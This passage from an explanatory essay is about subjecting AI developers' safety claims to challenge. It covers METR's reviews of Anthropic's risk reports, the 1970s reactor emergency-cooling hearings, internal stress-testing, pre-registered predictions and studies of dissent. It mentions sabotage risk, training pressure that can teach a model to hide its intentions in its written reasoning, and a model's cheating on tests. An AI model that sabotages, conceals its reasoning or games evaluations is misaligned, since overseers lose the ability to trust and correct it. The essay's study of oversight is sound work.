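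A safety argument can survive each objection separately but fail when the objections are combined. Suppose the outside team's better tools raise the model's score from 40% to 55%, and earlier models gained up to 25 points in their first three months. Three months of improvement without the better tools could raise the score to 65%. Both scores are well below the researchers' 80%, but the two gains together could reach it. The total would be lower if the outside team had built tools that employees would have built in those three months anyway, so the two sides would have to work out how much the gains overlap.

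A staff survey whose lowest answer option is "under 50%" could not settle any of these objections. Its wording can also influence the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the key question in Anthropic's survey appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

Even if the claim is true, the developer may infer too much from it. Anthropic treated automated AI research as an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, because a model that can't replace an AI researcher might still be able to automate some other kind of research.

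### The emergency-cooling hearings

One of the longest public challenges to a safety claim took place before the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, in the early 1970s. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel overheats. Manufacturers calculated that it would, but in small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without cooling the simulated core.

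The commission responded in June 1971 with interim rules that required the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Opponents of new reactors, advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputed the rules in one licensing case after another. The commission then moved the dispute to a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

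Manufacturers, electricity companies, the commission's staff and a coalition of citizens' groups submitted written testimony, and each side could cross-examine the others' witnesses. The hearing took more than 100 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript.

Cross-examination showed that some of the engineers who knew most about emergency cooling, including members of the commission's own staff and scientists at its laboratories, doubted that the interim rules were adequate. The commission's written case had not revealed this. The engineers had raised their doubts internally, as some of Boeing's unit members later did with theirs, but at the hearing an opponent could question them directly.

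The final rules, adopted at the end of 1973, lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees, restricted how far the tubes could oxidise and required cautious calculation methods. The critics had wanted much more, and licensing continued. Later evidence was more favourable to the manufacturers. From 1978, tests with a small nuclear reactor in Idaho showed that the fuel stayed cooler than the required methods predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic ones.

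The critics were right that the evidence in 1971 was too weak to support the claim. The emergency systems probably worked better than the critics feared, but nobody could have known that from the tests available at the time.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

A company can also assign its own employees to attack its argument. Two members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the company's 2025 sabotage report. Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had all the information that the authors had. The team checked the facts, independently analysed many of the results and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

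Anthropic published the critique alongside the report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the internal team and METR both raised doubts about parts of the argument and the evidence. The authors substantially revised their account of how sabotage could happen, and the reviews supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. The authors did not accept every objection and chose to publish without waiting for agreement.

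METR was reviewing the same drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of this the internal team achieved. One important correction followed a question from METR. Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

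METR also tried something close to cross-examination. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can't establish much, but the method takes little effort, and a company would struggle to prepare every employee to give the same misleading answer.

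Anthropic has continued to use the internal team. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it shared a draft of the team's review with METR. For the Claude Mythos Preview report, it again gave the team the text it redacted from the public version.

### Predictions fixed in advance

A developer can open its safety claim to challenge without an opponent by recording its predictions before it tests a new model. It writes down the scores it expects on certain tests, how it will count doubtful results, and what result would prove its safety argument wrong, then leaves a dated copy with an outsider. Once the results are in, anyone can check the predictions against them.

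In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more such predictions to calibrate its expectations and reveal surprises. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind's safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, especially because DeepMind was working to give its models some of the abilities whose absence made them safe.

Suppose a developer gives a range for each of 20 test scores and says it is 90% confident in each range. About 18 scores should fall inside their ranges. If only 14 do, the developer was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1 time in 90, provided the errors are independent. If all six of the other scores were above their ranges, the developer also tends to underestimate its models, which is the pattern drift would produce.

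Fixing the scoring rule in advance also prevents a developer from choosing, after the results are in, how to count cheating like that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer can still give ranges so wide that they can't be wrong, so a back-test should account for their width. The back-test also checks only predictions about capabilities, not the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether challenge changes judgments

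Leveson argues for challenging safety claims because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead. This is an argument about how people think, not a measurement of how many mistakes the change would prevent.

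*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) surveyed safety arguments from industry and found the kind of mistakes she describes. Errors of logic recurred, such as drawing a conclusion from evidence that does not bear on it. The survey shows that fallacies can survive in finished documents. It does not show that the systems were dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

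*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether appointing someone to disagree makes a group less likely to seek mainly information that supports what it already prefers. The experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's preference. Real disagreement reduced the bias toward supporting information more than a devil's advocate did.

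Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) obtained a similar result in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. People who heard a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard any of three kinds of devil's advocate. A likely reason is that listeners take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker has to make it.

Dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate was apparent only if the members combined what they had. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member had at first favoured the best candidate, because they discussed the evidence more intensively.

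These groups met briefly and had nothing at stake, whereas a stress-testing team may study a report for weeks and can find factual errors that are valid whatever the team's motives. The results are still a reason to choose challengers who doubt the claim. They may object to everything, though, so someone else has to judge which objections are good.

### Three objections to adversarial challenge

Challengers may share the developer's blind spots. Anthropic's internal team had the same information as the authors, yet the account of training pressure was corrected only after METR asked about it. Barrett's team reduced this danger by having members assess some questions alone before discussing them or reading the developer's view. It also included specialists in the safety of other kinds of systems, who may be quicker to think of a faulty software update than people who study scheming. But outsiders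 can question only what they know about, and much of that knowledge comes from the developer.

Speed is a more practical problem. METR began its review of the sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. By then Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Barrett's team needed about four person-months to produce one round of objections, with no replies from DeepMind. Six people working full time could in principle do that in about three weeks, but some of the work has to be done in sequence.

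Much of an AI safety argument, such as the claim that employees would notice misbehaviour, stays the same from one model to the next. Challengers could examine those parts between releases and save the weeks before a release for what has changed. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar when it settled emergency cooling in one long hearing instead of arguing about it again for every reactor.

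Finally, a company can ignore a challenge that cannot delay its decision. Anthropic's 2025 report was a pilot, and the company's policy did not yet require such reports, so no release depended on the outcome. The objections still led Anthropic to move away from exposing the reasoning of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to grading pressure. The improvement may not have lasted, because *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists such exposure among the topics of the company's August 2026 report.

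A challenger with the power to delay a product could block it indefinitely by raising one objection after another. A fixed limit would reduce this risk. For example, a serious objection could delay a release for 30 days, after which a third party would have to decide whether the developer had answered it.
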